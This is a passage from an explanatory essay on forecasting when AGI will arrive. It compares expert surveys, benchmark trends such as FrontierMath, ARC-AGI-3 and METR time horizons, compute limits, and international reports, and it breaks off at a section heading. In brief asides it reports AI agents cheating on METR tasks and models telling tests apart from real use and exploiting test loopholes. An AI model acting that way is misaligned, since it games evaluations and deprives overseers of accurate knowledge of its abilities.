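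The question also depends on agreement among panelists, which could come well after AGI itself if they argue about whether a system qualifies. An earlier LEAP question raised a related problem. It asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for what had happened, but the institute initially reported the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows why the two differ. If everyone gives a scenario a 30% chance and expects the outcome to be obvious, the share of the panel that chooses it will be either 0% or 100%, and the best single guess is 0%. The institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority.

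The panel's date of 2050 is three years later than AI Impacts' 2047, but this difference is almost no evidence that expert opinion has changed, because wording alone can move a date by decades. The panel's milestone is easier in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress, and both facts should have made its date earlier. But the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and its question has a different form.

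### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts counts anyone who has recently published in a leading venue as an expert. This rule is transparent and keeps the organisers from choosing people they agree with. But it includes many people near the start of their careers. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in their area. The rule also misses people who build leading models without publishing.

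A deeper objection is that writing AI papers and predicting AI progress are different skills. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Grace and colleagues accept this and say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual forecasting skill. The respondents' inconsistent answers about tasks and occupations support the objection.

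Superforecasters, by contrast, have proven forecasting skill, but mostly on events a few months or years away, and few of them have trained a neural network. It is unclear how well their skill carries over to a question about 2050.

So far, the choice between these groups has affected forecasts less than the choice between the two ways of asking for points on a curve, whose results differed by 17 years. In the 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters gave medians three years apart. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, neither the number of citations nor the time spent in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. The largest difference Grace and colleagues report is that people who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

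### Who declines to answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. AI Impacts considers its response rate normal for a large survey of specialists, and cites a recent survey of AI researchers with a rate of 4%. Still, the results can be biased if those who declined have different views from those who took part.

To try to prevent this, the organisers offered each person $50 and sent several reminders. They also described the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to join in or stay away. Some recipients may have recognised the survey anyway, because the invitation linked to earlier editions.

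The survey team also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant link with forecasts, but respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

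This kind of comparison can't detect differences of opinion between people who look alike on paper. If two professors are the same age and have equally long publication lists, one may find the question interesting while the other thinks it is nonsense and is less likely to spend 16 minutes on the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common that motive is.

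Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the sample, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts suggests a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents give different answers.

### Laboratory staff and everyone else

In "The AI expectations gap" (October 2026), Anthropic published surveys of its own employees and of US adults, both from August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

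These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2026 panel's date of 2050. A system that made a great discovery in chemistry but couldn't run a small office would meet the criterion in Anthropic's question but not the panel's definition of AGI. Anthropic's staff could therefore expect such a discovery by 2030 and AGI much later without contradicting themselves.

There is a good case for listening to people who work at AI labs, because they use models before the public does and can see whether the latest training runs are still producing gains. Outsiders can also be too slow to adjust their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in one LEAP survey expected the top score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one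 set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

The argument against relying on AI company employees is that they are not neutral. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and their income and status then depend on the company's success. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a warning from *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". This warning applies more to a chief executive's speech than to a survey of employees, although the company still decides whether to publish the survey results. Academics also have interests. For example, a professor who has spent 20 years on an alternative to neural networks has reason to hope that scaling fails.

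AI Impacts' data don't settle the matter, because its comparison of industry with academia includes all kinds of companies, and few respondents are likely to work at the handful of laboratories in question.

Inside knowledge helps staff at AI companies most in predicting the next year or two, because they have already seen some of the systems the public will use then. It helps them much less in predicting whether AI will match people at everything by 2040, which depends on problems nobody has solved yet, so there is less to offset their bias on that question.

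No census of AI experts exists, so anyone who combines the views of laboratory staff, academics and forecasters has to decide how much each group should count. Pollsters who survey the public can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the answers to match a census, as Anthropic did with the US census for a poll of 51,993 Americans.

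## How test results and trends are turned into dates

Forecasters who start from test results can show how they reached a date, which most survey respondents don't do. They choose a measure of AI's ability, see how fast it is rising, decide what level would count as AGI, and extend the trend to that level. The measurements are now good enough to make this worthwhile, but nobody knows what level on any existing test would count as AGI.

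### The milestones of 2016

In 2016, White House officials asked AI researchers how the government could recognise progress that might mean AGI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the replies into three kinds of milestone.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to gradually take on broader and less structured tasks. Their example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Nobody has built such a robot, but a single model can now do a wide range of office work and programming, so AI has come much closer to this milestone in computer work than in housework.

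AI in 2016 used different techniques for different applications, so others looked for one method that could replace several. Large language models, which learn many subjects in a single training run, fit that description well.

The remaining replies named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning. The council's example was a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or poetry in Russian, much faster. Current models can do all of these without extra training. They are still poor at retaining what they learn during use, but the milestone did not require that.

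AI had met two of the three milestones by about 2023, but no system qualified as AGI under the council's definition. The researchers had picked real advances but had not estimated how much work would remain after each one. Without such an estimate, meeting a milestone can show that AGI is closer, but not when it will arrive.

### FrontierMath from 6% to 98%

A test score is weak evidence of general ability if the system has seen the answers or practised on thousands of near-copies of the questions. Epoch AI tried to prevent both with FrontierMath, whose problems are original and unpublished. Its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 48 problems.

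When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model solved three problems, or 6.25%, according to Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test.

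OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that this access inflates its models' scores. If it did, the models should do better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the suspicion. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised version.

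Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5 on the test, the share of problems solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. All the available models together had solved 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that they would not pass 70% however many times they were run. Later models have since solved nearly everything in the hardest tier, so even a careful study of what current models can't do may be of little use in predicting what models will do a year later.

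### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

FrontierMath covers only mathematics, while the ARC-AGI series has the wider aim of measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few example grids that follow a hidden rule, which the system has to work out and apply.

By 2025, developers could train models for those versions even though the test questions were private. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that something like this had happened, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the name of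 the test.

The foundation replaced the static puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The designers treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline.

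Test conditions make a large difference to the scores. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. OpenAI pressed for the adapted set-up in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. It argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard set-up is a poor match for how developers run their models. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to report results from both set-ups.

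| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the set-up, but it must be an adapted set-up, because the model's score with the standard one is much lower.

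The score of "below 1%" in March comes from the standard set-up, while the "100%" in November comes from an adapted one. Scores in the standard set-up rose from below 1% to 81% in those eight months, which is still very fast. The adapted set-up is arguably closer to the human test, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to manage with the standard one. GPT-6 Astra's lead over people on 96% of levels also comes from the adapted set-up, where it used about half as many actions as they did on average.

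A model can do well on one version of the test and badly on the next. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who took the first two scores as a measure of general learning ability would have greatly overestimated this model. GPT-6.2 Astra does well on all three, but it may have a similar gap that no existing test exposes. ARC Prize said it was not calling GPT-6 Astra an AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite end, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the model as a genuine advance but predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

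### Proofs that nobody had written before

Open problems in mathematics can test AI systems without the risk of leaked answers, because no one has solved them yet. In 2026 AI systems settled several. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the local smoothing conjecture in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

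Some of the smaller results improve on existing mathematical bounds. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. GPT-6 Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years.

These proofs refute the strong claim that language models can only repackage what people have already worked out. They also weaken any argument for a late date that relies on machines lacking original insight. But they don't cover everything a mathematician does, because people had posed these questions long before and knew what would count as an answer. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that the Navier–Stokes proof has taught mathematicians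 little. A human proof of that importance would normally bring ideas that other people could use. The ARC Prize Foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, is about creating new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Where the same models do badly

The ARC Prize Foundation theorizes that for AI to automate a job, the underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics and programming satisfy both conditions, but much of medicine, management and politics does not provide such feedback.

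OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra fit this theory fairly well. Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% against 83%), but only slightly higher on LifeSciBench, a biology test (60.3% against 59.9%). In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, but a forecaster who used only the first score would have concluded that there was nothing left to improve.

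Models' weakest results are in judging research. In "TASTE", Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...", and found two newer models near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the small differences among models may be luck, but the gap between the models and people is too large for that. The models showed no improvement on this test even though they had improved so much at mathematics.

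Economic data provide a broader check. The economist Jason Furman, then a White House adviser, said in 2016 that AI would need "a much faster pace of innovation" to affect productivity growth noticeably. AI innovation has since reached that pace, but in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI rather than from work AI does.

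This is good evidence that AI is not yet doing a large part of the economy's work. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because firms take time to reorganise and the most capable models are only months old. AGI could therefore exist for some time before it showed up in the productivity figures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark percentages make poor trend lines because they stop at 100%. The evaluation group METR instead uses a scale with no upper limit, called the *time horizon*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

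METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. These times probably overstate how long the work would take in a professional's own job, because the contractors, whom METR compares to new hires, start without knowing the project. Someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

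An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and a program scores the attempts. The main objection to the whole method is that METR chose tasks that, unlike most jobs, are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. Agents also cheat, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

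Next, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here a reflects the agent's overall ability, and b controls how quickly success falls as task length t increases. At the 50% horizon, a − b·log₂ t is zero, so t = 2^(a/b). For any other success rate p, a − b·log₂ t equals the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)].

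METR's risk report of May 2026 put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. These differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings, so b is ln 4 ÷ 3, or about 0.46. The two horizons determine the whole curve, which gives the horizon for any other success rate.

| Required success rate | Horizon, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
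| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated from the curve, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the table explains how people can describe the same model both as able to do a day's work and as too unreliable to be left unsupervised.

A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of that length. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks are which can rely on the model much more than one who knows only the average.

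Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or one every six months. METR's line for 2019 to 2025 had a doubling time of about seven months. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the online post *METR Time Horizons* gave a new growth rate of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

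A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, and critics object that nothing grows exponentially for ever. METR considered an S-shaped curve but rejected it because it had seen no sign of slowing. It was sensible not to draw a particular S-curve, since the early data can't show where it would level off. But the lack of slowing is weak evidence that growth will continue at this rate, because an S-curve looks exponential until it starts to level off.

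### From a horizon to a date

If the current horizon is h on date T₀, and it doubles every D months, it reaches a target length H on the date

T = T₀ + D × log₂(H/h)

The risk report covers mid-February to mid-March 2026, so T₀ can be the start of March. Two possible targets are a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours) and one that takes a working year (2,000 hours). The table below uses the recent doubling time, the older one and a much slower one. It assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, which METR has found to be roughly true.

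| Target | 3.6 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | April 2027 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | March 2028 | February 2030 | December 2032 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | May 2028 | June 2030 | July 2033 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | April 2029 | March 2032 | July 2036 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds three doublings, which delays the date by 11 months on the fastest trend and by three years on the slowest. At a 99% success rate, AI would not be able to complete month-long tasks until 2030 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 2034 if it is 7 months.

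The starting point is uncertain too. METR's range for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 61 hours, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At a doubling time of seven months, any date in the table would be about two years later if calculated from the low end of that range rather than the high end.

It is hard to tell from this year's models which trend is right, because the two trends diverge in the range where METR can no longer measure well. By December the horizon would be about 30 hours on the older trend and about 70 on the recent one, but in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged that few of its tasks were hard enough for the latest models.

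It is also unclear what task length would count as AGI. No definition of AGI mentions one, and an AI that can do a month of programming may not be able to do a month of nursing or diplomacy. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If some necessary kind of work is a thousand times behind software, it needs ten more doublings to reach the same horizon, which adds three years on the recent trend and almost six on the older one.

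### Computing power

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. One important cause of the trend in METR's horizon is the computing power used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fivefold a year, or about 2.6-fold in the seven months the horizon took to double. If compute grew only twofold a year, a 2.6-fold increase would take 16 months. If horizons kept the same relationship to compute, they would then double every 16 months, and the projected date for month-long tasks at 50% success would move from May 2028 to April 2031.

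This calculation attributes all the progress to compute, although better algorithms also contributed. Algorithms could keep improving while spending on chips slowed. But researchers also need compute for their experiments, so tighter budgets would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

The recent, faster trend may include a gain that developers can make only once. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that devotes 1% of its compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without a much larger budget. Once the share reaches half, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. The post still gave the current pace as a reason for a median AGI date about three years away.

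### AI that does AI research

Limits on computing power could slow the trend, but using AI to do AI research could speed it up. As models improved, they would do more of the research that produces their successors, and doubling times would shrink. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Whether the process runs away depends on two rates. Suppose that horizons now double every seven months and that each doubling makes research 10% faster. Successive doublings would then take 7 months, 6.4 months, 5.8 months and so on, and their total would stay below 77 months however many there were. Taken literally, this means the horizon would become infinite within six and a half years. Well before then, the speedup would move the date for year-long tasks at 80% success from March 2032 to March 2030.

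Now suppose that each further doubling also requires 10% more research, because people have already found the easy improvements. The two effects cancel, and the ordinary exponential continues. The argument for an intelligence explosion therefore requires AI's help with AI research to grow faster than the difficulty of that research. METR tested its data up to March 2025 for a runaway curve and found that an exponential fitted much better. The later acceleration could be an early sign of a runaway curve, but the expansion of reinforcement learning explains it at least as well.

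Work that AI can't do also limits the gain. If AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual speed, the project would go only five times faster. That 20% might be waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones are worth running.

Evidence suggests this division is real. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures", Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But someone had already chosen the ten faults and found a way to measure them. Models did badly in the TASTE tests, where they had to judge which proposal was better with no measurement to guide them.

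### Four forecasts and the premise that divides them

Several prominent people have recently given dates, though not all for the same event.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do what most people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
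| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg's estimate comes from Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026), and Hassabis's comes from Kanchwala's October article. Both men helped found a company that is trying to build AGI. Their dates are close, but Hassabis's claim is bolder because his standard for AGI is much higher.

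Patel is the most informative case because he changed his mind and explained why. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, in large part because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

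Patel and Erdil could accept every measurement in this section and still disagree. If the recent trend continues, AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time by April 2027. If the older trend holds instead, and the requirement is 80% success on year-long tasks in some other field where AI lags a thousandfold, the date is early 2038. Whether the date is early or late depends on whether success in fields with quick, exact checks will soon spread to work without them, including choosing what to research. Patel's argument from mathematics to AI development depends on this happening. If it does, a median of 2040 is hard to defend.

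TASTE is the most direct test of the premise so far, and its results support the later dates. However, it has only 92 pairs of proposals, all about AI safety. Forecasters would learn more from a larger version covering several sciences than from another record in mathematics. If a model reached 77% on that version, it would be a good reason to make the late dates earlier.

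## How international reports combine the evidence without giving a date

Patel and Erdil each risked being wrong by giving a date for a milestone. Experts writing for many governments have avoided that risk. The International AI Safety Report, the OECD's scenarios and the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI describe how far AI might advance, but none gives a year by which AGI is more likely than not.

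### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for evidence to inform their decisions, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio chairs the team of just over 30 people who write it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

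Members of the advisory panel only give technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content and incorporate comments "where appropriate", so a government can object to a sentence through its nominee but cannot remove it. Most of the "over 100 experts" behind the 2026 edition are advisers or reviewers rather than authors.

Bengio and colleagues do not describe a vote or a procedure for minority statements. Bengio, the chair, takes ultimate responsibility for the text, but according to a disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or any government. Contributors who dislike a passage have little reason to write a dissent, because nobody has claimed that they agree with it.

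Members of a consensus panel have to find wording they can all accept. A survey requires no agreement and shows how many people gave each answer. In the International AI Safety Report, the writers decide which disagreements to mention and how much space each side gets. The report can therefore draw on both the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic gains from AI, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that people could lose control of it. But when the report attributes a view to "some experts", a reader can't tell whether that means half of the contributors or three of them.

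### Progress to 2030 in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its chapter on the years to 2030 starts with the inputs to AI. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, training data have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Multiplying the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency gives the equivalent of 10 to 30 times more compute every year. Compounded over five years, the high end of that range is more than 200 times the low end.

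Bengio and colleagues then consider what could stop this growth. On current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and they think the US power supply can probably expand enough to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but a leading company can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by getting a larger share of the world's chips.

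High-quality text is closer to running out. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of it, and developers already train on nearly that much. Models can generate more training data in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but in strategic planning or creative writing, errors in this data may build up from one generation of models to the next.

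Money is the least certain input. A leading training run costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If sales are lower than expected, companies may cut their spending even if chips and electricity are available.

The chapter is inconsistent about how much training compute could grow by 2030. Its opening summary gives a 125-fold increase, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, these increases would take three and five years respectively.

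Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI progress could plausibly plateau, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They also report disagreement about whether models' skill in mathematics and programming will carry over to fields such as law, and about how quickly organisations will put AI's existing capabilities to use.

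The reports also give probabilities for one disputed question, whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. They cite Forecasting Research Institute forecasts in which AI experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that six years' worth of progress would happen in two. The forecast rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. The chapter doesn't specify whose forecast this was, but it was presumably the superforecasters', because the experts started above 18%. If so, the superforecasters mainly doubted that even very good AI researchers would speed up progress that much.

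### What changed after January 2025

The first edition, published in January 2025, ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition, pointed out that its discussion of reducing risk was mainly about technical methods. The 2026 edition is narrower and concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems.

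Bengio decided within the year that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and began to issue shorter Key Updates. The first, published in October 2025, revised two judgements about AI's abilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

Developers had previously improved models mainly by making them larger. By October 2025, many of the biggest gains came from rewarding models for correct solutions after the initial training and from giving them more time to compute an answer. Evidence of progress included gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the best score had risen from below 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26%.

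The other revision was about agents, which a year earlier could complete only small tasks in limited demonstrations. By October 2025 some could plan and carry out multi-step work, although they were still unreliable in realistic settings. The length of software task that the best agents completed half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best score had risen from about 40% to over 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognised that the SWE-bench result was weaker evidence, because models seemed to have memorised some of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, partly for that reason, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026).

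By the 2026 edition, testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model.

Both editions gave nearly the same range of possible futures, from little progress to a great deal. Yet Bengio and colleagues reported that events since the first edition had mostly matched its rapid trajectories, which should have made the slow end of the range seem less likely. Suppose a reader in January 2025 gave slow progress one chance in three, and the following year's results were half as likely if slow progress lay ahead as if it did not. The reader's estimate should then have fallen to one in five, a change that a range without probabilities cannot show.

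### The OECD's indicators and scenarios

The four scenarios in the 2026 edition come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extended existing trends, using information available up to October 2025. The OECD's expert group on AI futures reviewed the result.

Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with the OECD's nine AI capability indicators, which compare AI with people on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human-level. In late 2024, the most advanced systems were at level 2 or 3 on every indicator. The table gives the levels they imagine for 2030. Its last row gives the length of software task that AI would complete in at least half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person.

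| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
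| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task, mid-2030 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues use the name AGI only for a variant of the last scenario in which all nine indicators, including the two for physical work, reach 5. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, so the ordinary version of the scenario would already include AGI by that definition. The most widely endorsed international report on AI thus treats AGI by 2030 as plausible, although a reader searching it for an AGI forecast could easily miss this.

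The figures in the last row depend on simple assumptions about the trend in task length. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If progress continues, the doubling time stays the same. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The figure of four hours that Hobbs and colleagues gave for 2030 if progress stalled was out of date almost immediately. Their paper appeared in February 2026, and the low end of METR's range for that February and March was already five hours. AI could still plateau, and Hobbs and colleagues note that progress might continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop. But in software it would now stop at a higher level than their scenario describes.

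The AI of December 2026 does not fit any single column. It already reasons about mathematics at a researcher's level, which happens by 2030 in the "slows" scenario. Household robots and learning on the job are much closer to the first column. Hobbs and colleagues anticipated this unevenness with eight variants of their scenarios. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems carry out long tasks and produce useful creative work but cannot retain anything new they learn after training. That variant describes today's agents better than any of the four main scenarios.

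### What the OECD's experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they considered the future of AI too uncertain. But they asked the nine experts what they expected, and the answers matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

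The middle scenarios therefore had more support than the extremes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reproduces all four scenarios but omits the level of support for each, which would have helped readers decide how seriously to take them.

The two documents are also less independent than they look. Of the nine experts, Bengio chairs the international report and six others, including Stuart Russell, are among its senior advisers. Members of the report's writing team also commented on the OECD paper. The international report is therefore partly citing its own contributors' opinions when it cites the scenarios as support for a wide range of outcomes.

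Nine people, most of them computer science professors, are too few to represent the field, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons the experts gave. The experts expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and digital assistance than in robotics or open-ended social tasks, because good training data are abundant for the first group and scarce for the second. They disagreed on whether short reasoning exercises would lead to long-term planning in complex environments.

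### The United Nations panel

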